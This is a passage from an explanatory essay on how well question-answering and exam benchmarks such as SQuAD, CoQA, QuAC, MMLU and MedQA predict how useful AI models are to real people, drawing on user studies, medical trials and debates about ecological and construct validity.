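| GPT-4o alone, free reply | 99 | 85 | 73 | 97 | 72 |
| People with GPT-4o | 92 | 70 | 52 | 84 | 79 |
| People alone (Llama group) | 81 | 45 | 40 | 46 | 79 |
| Llama alone, letter only | 43 | 30 | 30 | 57 | 31 |
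| Llama alone, free reply | 88 | 64 | 41 | 62 | 49 |
| People with Llama | 86 | 62 | 46 | 67 | 72 |

GPT-4o helped people a good deal in mathematics and physics, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in mathematics. On moral scenarios they did much better than Llama alone, but no better than people without help.

GPT-4o was 25 points ahead of Llama on average when the models replied freely. Its users were 9 points ahead of Llama's, or 5 points if they had tried the questions alone first. A company comparing the two models on the benchmark would expect a much larger difference than its customers would get. It would still choose the right model, since GPT-4o's users did better in all five subjects.

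A model's accuracy on a question poorly predicted how accurately people answered that question with the model's help. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. A perfect match was impossible because each accuracy figure comes from a limited number of answers, but the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if people with a chatbot had done as well as the chatbot alone. The model's accuracy predicted how much people improved with its help even less well, with a correlation of about 0.26.

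The letter-only test was the worst predictor of how accurately people answered with a chatbot, with an average error of 21 points. Letting the model reply freely cut the error to 10 points. So part of the error came from using an answer format that suits automatic scoring, and changing the format removed that part without the need to recruit participants. SQuAD has a similar problem, since a full-sentence answer gets a low F1.

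### Why people and the model got different results

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern the benchmark is built on, in which the person passes on the question more or less unchanged, the model answers, and the person submits that answer.

In more than 300 conversations, people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Most of these people didn't start by closely rewording the question. Often they asked a related question that left out a fact needed to solve the problem. For example, one of the study's questions asks which of four numbers could not have been rounded to 500. Someone who typed only "what rounds to 500?" might get a good reply that didn't help them choose.

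People working with a model also sometimes correctly answered questions that the model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of those conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the person had asked. In others, people noticed the model's mistake, especially when using Llama. When people had first tried a question alone, using the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong.

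The researchers acknowledge several limits. They told people which questions to ask, whereas someone with their own question may try harder or phrase it differently. Participants were paid workers who answered 13 questions in a row, including one attention check. This weakens the study's ecological validity, or how well its findings apply to real use. The ban on copying probably also widened the gap between people and the model. Chang and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that a real question is usually in someone's head, with no text to copy.

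They also used the conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to imitate their participants. Its simulated chats with GPT-4o predicted people's accuracy on new questions with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.41 before the training and 0.49 for GPT-4o's free replies. Before training, the simulated user made too few of the mistakes people make, which fits the complaint that simulated customers are too cooperative.

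ChatBench built on a smaller study from the GPT-3 era, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), in which 342 crowdworkers answered MMLU questions, with help from one of four models on half of the questions. People with TextDavinci, a large instruction-tuned model, got 69% right, and people with the other three models got between 48% and 54%. TextBabbage, a much smaller instruction-tuned model, helped people about as much as Davinci, a large model without instruction tuning.

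In nutrition, TextBabbage scored worst of the four when tested alone but tied with TextDavinci as the most useful assistant. In US foreign policy, Davinci scored best alone and Jumbo worst, but people did better with Jumbo. The study had only six questions per subject, so chance could explain some of these reversals. Chance is less likely to explain why people changed how they asked as they got to know a model. One person found that Davinci responded better to "cancer is caused by..." than to a question about what causes cancer. A benchmark with fixed questions doesn't measure how easily people learn to use a model or whether they need such tricks.

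### Members of the public with medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom up to two of ten medical scenarios each. The scenarios were more like everyday life than an exam. They were written in the second person and described a problem, such as a persistent headache, along with details of the patient's life and medical history. Some of the details were irrelevant, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

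Participants had to decide what care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024.

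| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer named one | below 34.5 | below 34.5 | below 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right level of care | below 44.2 | below 44.2 | below 44.2 |

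The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users did, about 47% of the control group would have.

The first three rows of the table show where the help was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69% when they had to rely on what participants told them. The share of participants' answers that included a relevant condition was at least another 34 points lower, so more of the loss came after the models had given good advice than before.

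To see how the early loss happened, the researchers read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added more later. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask about them. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

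The later loss arose because the models mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. This is barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random, so people had little idea which to believe.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases,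 far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

The participants weren't ill, and somebody with a frightening headache might describe it more fully, or panic. Developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether users would benefit. An exam can make a chatbot look worse than it would be with a patient, as well as better. After another team reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test had forced the model to choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions.

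### Trials in which an assistant helped

Several trials from 2026 found clear benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students diagnosed cases with a language model and 34 without one. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of the others got the diagnosis right.

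Qualified doctors gained less, as they had less room to improve. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Citations made physicians trust the model more, whether or not its answer was correct. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, the share of initially wrong physicians who accepted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of initially right physicians who resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

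A benchmark score measures how often a model is wrong, but not how convincing its wrong answers are. In this trial, whether doctors adopted the model's mistakes depended on how convincing they were. Accuracy still improved, because the model corrected many more errors than it caused.

These doctors and students probably did better than Bean and colleagues' participants because they knew which facts in a case mattered and could judge a suggested diagnosis. Patients can't do either very well, but a chatbot can partly make up for this by asking the questions a doctor would ask. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the specialist a report. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone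 and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 points with the chatbot and 1.73 without it, and patients who used it found communication easier. These results are worthwhile, but shorter visits don't show that patients were correctly diagnosed or recovered.

Teaching people to use a chatbot can help too. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 2,113 people in China the same health chatbot. Half of them first watched videos of up to 30 seconds on topics such as how to start a conversation. Raters used the conversations to score how well people understood their health needs, and those who had watched the videos averaged 2.95, compared with 2.34 for the rest. People over 40 gained twice as much as younger ones. Since both groups used the same chatbot, no benchmark score for the model could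 have predicted the difference. The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

### Grading finished work

Another approach is to leave the user out and grade what an AI agent produces. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, and its score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

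This kind of evaluation is much closer to what people pay for than a reading test is. It covers producing a piece of work, which SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC leave out. A judge can accept good work that looks nothing like the professional's, because no program compares the result with a stored answer.

The Remote Labor Index is also quicker to run than user studies. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, after stronger models had come out. Developers can run the index on each new model before release, and the rise in scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months would have been hard to follow with randomized trials.

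The index leaves out the client's part in the work. Somebody had already decided what each project was and described it well enough for a professional to do it. Bean and colleagues' participants often failed at that stage, so an agent that does excellent work from a clear description might do badly for a client who can't write one. The client doesn't judge the results either. At a score of 41.3%, more than half of the results are worse than a professional's, and the score doesn't measure whether a client could tell which ones. An expert user, on the other hand, might get a lot of value from a flawed result by fixing it in ten minutes, but the index would count that result as a failure.

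The index also covers only work that people hire freelancers to do, so it would be a poor guide to which assistant should advise a tenant about her deposit.

### How far the results apply to SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC

None of these studies used SQuAD, CoQA or QuAC. The closest work is the live conversations about QuAC passages described earlier, in which crowdworkers judged the systems' answers but didn't need them for anything. Any argument that the studies' results apply to these benchmarks therefore has to rely on how similar the tasks are.

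In the most similar study, *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people with no experience in the field nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Everyone had the manual and an assistant that searched it for the five most relevant passages, showed them, and wrote a reply. The assistant ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

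With all three models, people using the assistant answered more questions correctly than the assistant did when the researchers gave it the questions directly. The opposite happened with GPT-4o in mathematics and physics. One likely reason is that people could paste the question in, as most did at first, without losing anything by rewording it. If that failed, they split the question up or gave the assistant an excerpt they had found themselves. They could also check its reply against the manual.

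The difference in results between people using the 70-billion-parameter model and those using the 8-billion one was too small to distinguish from chance, although the larger model did better alone. People using the smallest model got fewer answers right, but rated it about as highly as other people rated the larger models. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring results. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), people searching together found the work less demanding with AI agents than with Google Search, but didn't think they had performed any better.

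The flight manual study had no group with the manual alone, so it can't show that the assistant was better than looking things up in the index. It did reveal a mistake that a benchmark would probably miss. One question was how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle, and people copied it without noticing that a full circle leaves the plane flying in its original direction.

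*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long texts, among its nine benchmarks. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 80.6% of the QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 51.5% for people working alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues then took questions on which the model was least confident from all but one of the benchmarks, and showed people its two likeliest answers with explanations. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

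Most of that gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, its suggestions didn't help them significantly. A model's score is most informative in this situation, where people can hand over the whole problem and mostly accept the reply, because they will do about as well as the model.

A tenant with a question about her lease can upload it, so unlike someone asking a medical question, she doesn't have to know which details to describe. Much of the early loss that Bean and colleagues found would disappear. The assistant's ability to find the right deposit in the text, which SQuAD-style questions test, would then matter a great deal. But she would still have to choose the question and decide whether to believe the reply, and nothing in SQuAD's design makes it better than MMLU or MedQA at predicting how well she would do so. Its scores may well be worse predictors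 for a chat assistant, because SQuAD's F1 metric penalizes a correct answer for containing extra words and MMLU's scoring does not.

In all these text studies, the researchers wrote the questions. *Is This It?* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2024) instead recorded what nine people said while doing practical jobs, such as replacing a computer's hard drive, with spoken help from a system that ran on a headset. Of their 284 remarks, 38% asked for help and 42% were people talking to themselves. One man held up a part and asked, "Is this it?" The system had just named the part he was looking for, but the instructions alone were not enough to answer his question. The system's replies also tended to be too long for people with their hands full.

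Bohus and colleagues add that a good helper sometimes speaks without being asked, to prevent a mistake or clear up confusion. In 2024, they knew of no benchmark that tested this. The tenant who doesn't know she has to send her landlord a new address needs this kind of help.

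## The argument that these benchmarks do not measure usefulness, and the replies

Some researchers would deny that a score on SQuAD, CoQA or QuAC measures how useful a model is, even if the model read every passage perfectly and a careful person marked every answer. They object to where the questions came from and what the format accepts as an answer. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) makes this argument most fully. Manning is also one of CoQA's three authors.

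The paper is about language user interfaces, systems that people talk or type to in order to get something done, such as booking a flight or finding a figure in a database. Applied to the three benchmarks, the argument has four premises:

1. A test of usefulness must sample the needs of the people likely to use the system.
2. SQuAD's questions came from paid workers who had no need of the answers.
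3. Helping someone includes acts that the answer format excludes, such as asking what they meant or carrying out a task.
4. Scoring each turn separately, with the right answers to earlier questions filled in, can't show whether a system recovers from its own errors.

The conclusion is that a high score is weak evidence of usefulness. De Vries and colleagues don't separately criticize the benchmarks for leaving out tasks or questions from the assistant to the user, but the conversations they want researchers to record could include both.

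### How the benchmarks depart from real use

The paper's central idea is ecological validity, the degree to which a test's findings hold in the natural setting it is meant to represent. De Vries and colleagues recommend four steps to achieve it. Researchers first find a group of people who could do some task better with a language interface than with what they use now. They then record these people doing the task with the help of a "wizard", a person who plays the part of the unbuilt system and turns each request into a database query or other action. They train a model on these recordings. Finally, people from the same group use the model, and the researchers measure how satisfied they are with it compared with an ordinary interface or a rival model.

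The last step has a weakness, because people can be just as satisfied with a model that helps them less, as the flight manual study found.

De Vries and colleagues name five ways recent benchmarks depart from this procedure. The table gives an example of each from their paper and shows which of the five apply to SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC.

| Departure | Example | SQuAD | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
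| Synthetic language, written by a program | "open the yellow door, then go to the key behind you" | no | no | no |
| Artificial task that nobody needs done | a guessing game about a hidden object in a picture | partly, since the questioner can already see the answer | partly, for the same reason | no |
| No prospective users | computer science students inventing questions about databases | yes | yes | yes |
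| Scripts and priming | a worker told to find Chinese food in the south asks for "a place to dine at in the south" | partly, through a reminder to ask hard questions | partly, through instructions to cover the whole story | slightly, through a heading and an opening paragraph |
| Single turn | questions typed into a search engine | yes | no | no |

The paper lists SQuAD among the benchmarks built without prospective users. It doesn't list CoQA or QuAC, but it gives only a few examples of each kind of problem, so their omission doesn't show that they avoid these problems.

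The best evidence that the choice of questioner matters comes from questions about pictures. The VQA dataset, inspired partly by the goal of helping blind people, has more than 750,000 questions. But sighted crowdworkers wrote them, following instructions to stump a "smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions were often incomplete or conversational and almost always began with "what", and 21% required reading text in the picture. Many had no answer because the photograph was poor or showed the wrong thing. Models of the time struggled with these questions, especially those that required reading text.

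VizWiz supports the premise that a test of usefulness should sample users' needs, because a team that chose a system by its VQA score could have picked one that couldn't read a label. The counts of false premises described earlier suggest that SQuAD 2.0's questions also differ from those of real users.

### Questions that seek knowledge and questions that test it

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, trace two reasons for building question-answering systems to two English universities. At Cranfield, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing a library. Research in that tradition aims to give users what they are looking for, and the person asking knows less than the system. At Manchester, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its answers to an interrogator, and in that tradition the person asking knows more than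 the system.

They sort 56 datasets this way, putting both versions of SQuAD under Manchester and QuAC and CoQA under Cranfield. SQuAD clearly belongs under Manchester, since its question writers had the answer in front of them. QuAC's placement is reasonable, since the students who asked its questions could not see the text. CoQA's is harder to defend, because its questioners could read the whole passage and were told to mix simple questions with tricky ones, as an examiner would.

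The claim that the questioners had no need of the answers is hardest to defend for QuAC, because its students could learn what the section contained only by asking. Choi and colleagues give this as a reason why matching strings of words helps a system less on QuAC than on SQuAD or CoQA. But the students hadn't chosen their topics, and nothing in their lives depended on the answers. They also earned more per question as a dialogue went on, which gave them a reason to keep asking after the point where someone who simply wondered about the origin of Daffy Duck's lisp would have stopped. The claim is therefore true of SQuAD and CoQA but only half true of QuAC, whose students didn't have the answers but didn't need them either.

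A question can be realistic even if its writer had no use for the answer. SQuAD includes a question about which Shakespeare scholar is currently on a university's faculty, and a person applying there might well ask the same thing. The answer and the reading required are the same whether an applicant or a crowdworker asks. But the writer's situation does affect the mix of questions. Workers hurrying through a paragraph will ask mostly about names, dates and short phrases in it, and never about whether to apply to the university.

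Sampling the questions people ask now also has a drawback. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber point out that people avoid questions they expect a system to fail. Users of voice assistants, for example, learn to keep their sentences simple and avoid unusual names. A test made only of their requests would give developers little reason to fix the weaknesses that shaped those requests, while questions written to be hard might expose them. This is a good reason to have both kinds of test, but a test of hard questions still doesn't measure how well a system serves people today.

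Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber use IBM's Watson to show how much the two purposes can differ. In 2011, 122 answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were enough to convince people that Watson could beat two human champions, because quiz questions separate stronger players from weaker ones well. IBM then had trouble turning Watson into a product. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber suggest that moving from quiz questions to customers' questions may have been one difficulty, though a business can fail for many other reasons.

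SQuAD also falls short as a test in the Manchester tradition. Quiz writers often take pride in a well-made question and try to rule out shortcuts. SQuAD's workers had an incentive to write quickly, and they left clues in their wording because they could see the paragraph. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber blame this for the shortcuts that later researchers found, such as the reliance on words shared by the question and the paragraph, which Jia and Liang exploited.

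### Help that an answer span cannot give

A system limited to answer spans can't ask the user anything, even though people often fail to express a complicated need in a single search query. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, 2019) reports an experiment in which one good clarifying question made the top search result relevant over 170% more often. That figure is a best case because it comes from an idealized "oracle" model. A real system would sometimes pick an unhelpful question.

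The experiment used a fixed dataset of more than 10,000 clarifying questions and answers, covering 198 search topics. A fixed dataset can therefore reward a system for asking clarifying questions, and SQuAD and QuAC fail to do so because of their particular formats. De Vries and colleagues also want recordings of people's requests paired with the actions that carried them out, so that a program could check whether a system did the right thing.

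Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that many helpful tasks, such as booking a flight, require finding an answer in a supplied text, so a system that can't do this will fail at them too. This seems right, but an assistant could read well and still not be useful. The reply also supports measuring reading ability more than it supports using F1, which gives lower scores to answers written as full sentences.

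How much help the reading provides also depends on the person. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the utility of a system as a difference:

utility = what a person can do after using the system − what the person could do before, or without it

In their full version, "what a person can do" is a list of measures, such as the quality of decisions and how much the person remembers later, for a particular user, goal and setting. The formula does not include the model's accuracy. In Chang and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o on its own was 99% accurate in elementary mathematics and 97% accurate in physics, but it raised people's scores by 14 points in mathematics and 29 in physics, because people already knew more of the mathematics.

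SQuAD's questioners had a paragraph of about 117 words on the screen. Even a perfect answer is almost useless to a reader who can see so short a text, but the same skill could be very useful to someone with a 406-page flight manual. SQuAD's score is the same for both readers because nobody measured how well people would do without the system.

Mondal and Bhardwaj support their case with 28 examples from education, health care, software and law. One is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed 67% of cases in use. Its test results were misleading, but it predicts a medical condition and doesn't generate text, so it is weak evidence about reading benchmarks. The examples illustrate failures, so they can't show how often a good score is misleading.

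### Recovering from an error

If a system misunderstands a request in a way that no human helper would, the user rephrases it or complains. The conversation then differs from any that the researchers recorded with a human helper. De Vries and colleagues conclude that only a test in which people talk to the system can measure how well it recovers.

This objection applies fully to CoQA and QuAC, which give a system the gold history at every turn. SQuAD has no turns, so the objection applies to it only as a complaint that it leaves out conversation. QuAC's HEQ-D scores whole dialogues but has the same problem. A system gets no credit for a dialogue if it answers one question badly, even if it does well on every later question, so HEQ-D doesn't distinguish a system that recovers from an error from one that never does.

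Li and colleagues compared evaluation using the gold history with live conversations, and found that it ranked systems fairly well when one was clearly better but poorly when the differences were small. This is a milder finding than the objection might suggest, but the workers in that study only had to keep asking about a topic. They weren't trying to finish a task in which an early mistake could spoil the later steps.

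### The reply that SQuAD only tests reading

SQuAD's creators said that their dataset tested reading comprehension, and never that it measured helpfulness. *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) defends tests of that kind. It points out that "What is 2 + 3?", "What's the fastest route to the hospital?" and "Who killed JFK?" have little in common except that they are questions. Question answering is therefore a format for many different tasks, much as filling in blanks is.

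Gardner and colleagues give three reasons for using the question-answering format. First, people may really want answers to their questions, as when they use a search engine. Second, researchers may want to probe what a system has understood. Third, researchers may want to transfer what a model has learned from one task to another, as when one team used a model trained on SQuAD to extract facts about how people and things are related.

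They classify reading comprehension as probing. They argue that someone who wanted to know something would just look at the passage instead of asking such questions. A reading test therefore has no natural set of questions to sample, and the rule that a test must sample users' needs doesn't apply to it. This doesn't refute the premise about sampling, which concerns only tests of usefulness, but it does mean that SQuAD's unnatural questions are not a flaw in a test of reading.

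The reply works only as long as people keep to the narrow claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, so the same score can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to broad claims, arguing that a finite dataset can't stand for a general ability such as understanding language, any more than a museum can hold the world. The comparison and the title come from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He finds odd collections such as a Carrot Room, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

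Their examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tests, but the criticism also applies to the hope of SQuAD's creators that their dataset would lead towards general language understanding. SQuAD scores were a good measure of how well models answered factual questions about encyclopedia text but a worse measure of reading in general, since models lost many points on product reviews.

Many benchmark builders give little evidence of what their scores mean. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, who also led the medical trial described earlier, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced tests of language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. SQuAD is too old to be in the sample, but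 many newer tests are evidently also far from real use.

The review also shows how to judge a benchmark by how broad a claim it is used to support. In one worked example, Bean and colleagues call GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning. A similar judgement could apply to SQuAD, and usefulness is even further from what SQuAD tests than logical reasoning is from school mathematics.

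### Whether a reading test could predict usefulness anyway

The premises don't establish the conclusion, because a test that doesn't sample users' needs could still be good evidence of usefulness if its scores correlated closely with usefulness. An optician's chart has no road signs on it, for example, but it can help show whether someone can read them.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the view that a reading score can serve as a general guide to a model's abilities. The study compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 instruction-tuned models. If reasoning tests and knowledge tests measured different things, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. For abilities of this kind, the rankings often agreed as well across categories as within them, so a model that does well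 on one such test tends to do well on others.

The same result makes it harder to say what any one of the tests measures. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design, such as multiple choice, agreed better than benchmarks meant to test the same ability. Some of the agreement may also come from the range of model sizes, from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, since very large models usually beat very small ones at almost everything. The scores would be less help to a buyer choosing between two strong assistants. The researchers also left out every benchmark that needed human graders or more than one turn, so their results can't show whether the scores predict what happens when people use the models.

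In the trials described earlier, exam scores were poor predictors of how well people did with a model's help. This is a reason to doubt that reading scores would predict it much better, but not proof.

An invented example shows roughly what "weak evidence" means. Suppose half the assistants a company is considering would serve its customers well, and that 80% of the good ones and 60% of the others score above 85 on SQuAD. An assistant that scores above 85 then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, chance of being a good choice, compared with 50% before the company saw the score. If the poor candidates include many old span programs, so that 90% of them score above 85, the chance is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%, and a high score counts slightly against an assistant. How much the score is worth therefore depends on which systems the company is comparing.

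### The case for fixed tests

Asking people to judge every system is slow, and the work grows with each new system. In the 1960s, Cleverdon instead collected a set of queries and relevant documents once and reused it for all systems. Some librarians and researchers objected at the time, and the debate has continued. TREC, a series of workshops, used this approach to test search systems on shared collections. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber cite an estimate that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009.

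Shared tests had a similar effect on research into speech recognition and machine translation. According to a historical account that Raji and colleagues cite, researchers who could once report results twice a year could now check an experiment every hour. Answer spans further reduce the work of testing. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) note in *QA Dataset Explosion* that dataset builders only have to write the questions, and that the limited choice of answers makes it easier to define which are acceptable.

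A rough calculation shows how expensive the alternative is. Suppose 50% of people succeed at a task with one assistant and 55% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study in which each person does one task needs this many people for each assistant:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

A developer testing ten versions of a model would need 15,600 people, and another 1,560 for the next version. Rerunning SQuAD 2.0's 8,862 test questions requires no people. Giving each person several tasks would reduce the number of people needed, but not to zero.

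*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. It adds that a test that can't rate a system's general ability can still be useful if it responds to a meaningful change. A developer who changes how a model searches through documents could therefore use SQuAD-style questions to check that the model hasn't become worse at finding answers, without treating the score as a measure of usefulness.

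TREC's success also supports fixed tests more than it supports SQuAD. Researchers in the Cranfield tradition try to make their stored queries resemble what users search for, so they accept that a test should sample users' needs. Natural Questions, which uses real searches, belongs to the same tradition. De Vries and colleagues consider it much more realistic than benchmarks like SQuAD, although it allows only one question at a time.

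They also suggest collecting small realistic sets for testing and continuing to train on whatever is plentiful. Realistic conversations are expensive to collect, and the careful collections of earlier decades mostly contained tens to hundreds of utterances, too few for training a modern model. Bohus and colleagues, who ran the headset study, propose a cycle in which researchers record questions that people ask a working assistant, turn them into a fixed test, improve models on it, and then put the models back into the assistant to see whether people are better off. The new conversations then provide new questions.

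Even tests in which an AI agent carries out tasks have this problem. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about SWE-bench, where agents repair software, and τ-bench, where they serve simulated customers. The tasks, users and rules in such a test may not match those of the product a company is about to release, so someone has to show that the results apply to that product.

### Who would accept which conclusion

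Hardly anyone in this literature defends the claim that a high reading score shows that an assistant is useful. The creators of the three datasets never made it. Raji and colleagues find the boldest claims in companies' publicity. In 2021, for example, when Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, the company called it a milestone toward general AI. The argument that these benchmarks do not measure usefulness is therefore mainly a warning to people who read leaderboards and advertisements.

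*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That is close to true of SQuAD as a measure of helpfulness, but it is too harsh for SQuAD as a measure of reading, because researchers have tested SQuAD models on new passages, misleading sentences and missing questions, and so know a good deal about what its scores mean. De Vries and colleagues wouldn't go that far either, since they think artificial tasks can still be useful for trying out new ideas about how models learn.

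Gardner and colleagues could accept that SQuAD is weak evidence of usefulness without faulting the dataset, because they consider probing a system's understanding worthwhile in itself. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber could accept it too, and would ask researchers to state their purpose before they start. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains why that matters to anyone who picks a benchmark by its description, since the stated goal can sound like what the reader wants to know while the questions measure something else.

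The sharper disagreement is about what researchers should do next. De Vries and colleagues advise against starting projects that aim for small gains on unrealistic benchmarks, since nobody knows whether such gains benefit users. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber agree that hard, artificial questions are unlikely to change how a smart assistant replies soon, but they want universities to keep writing them, because companies have little reason to and the questions may reveal blind spots. A researcher could follow both pieces of advice by writing new questions that expose a weakness instead of trying to gain another half-point on SQuAD.
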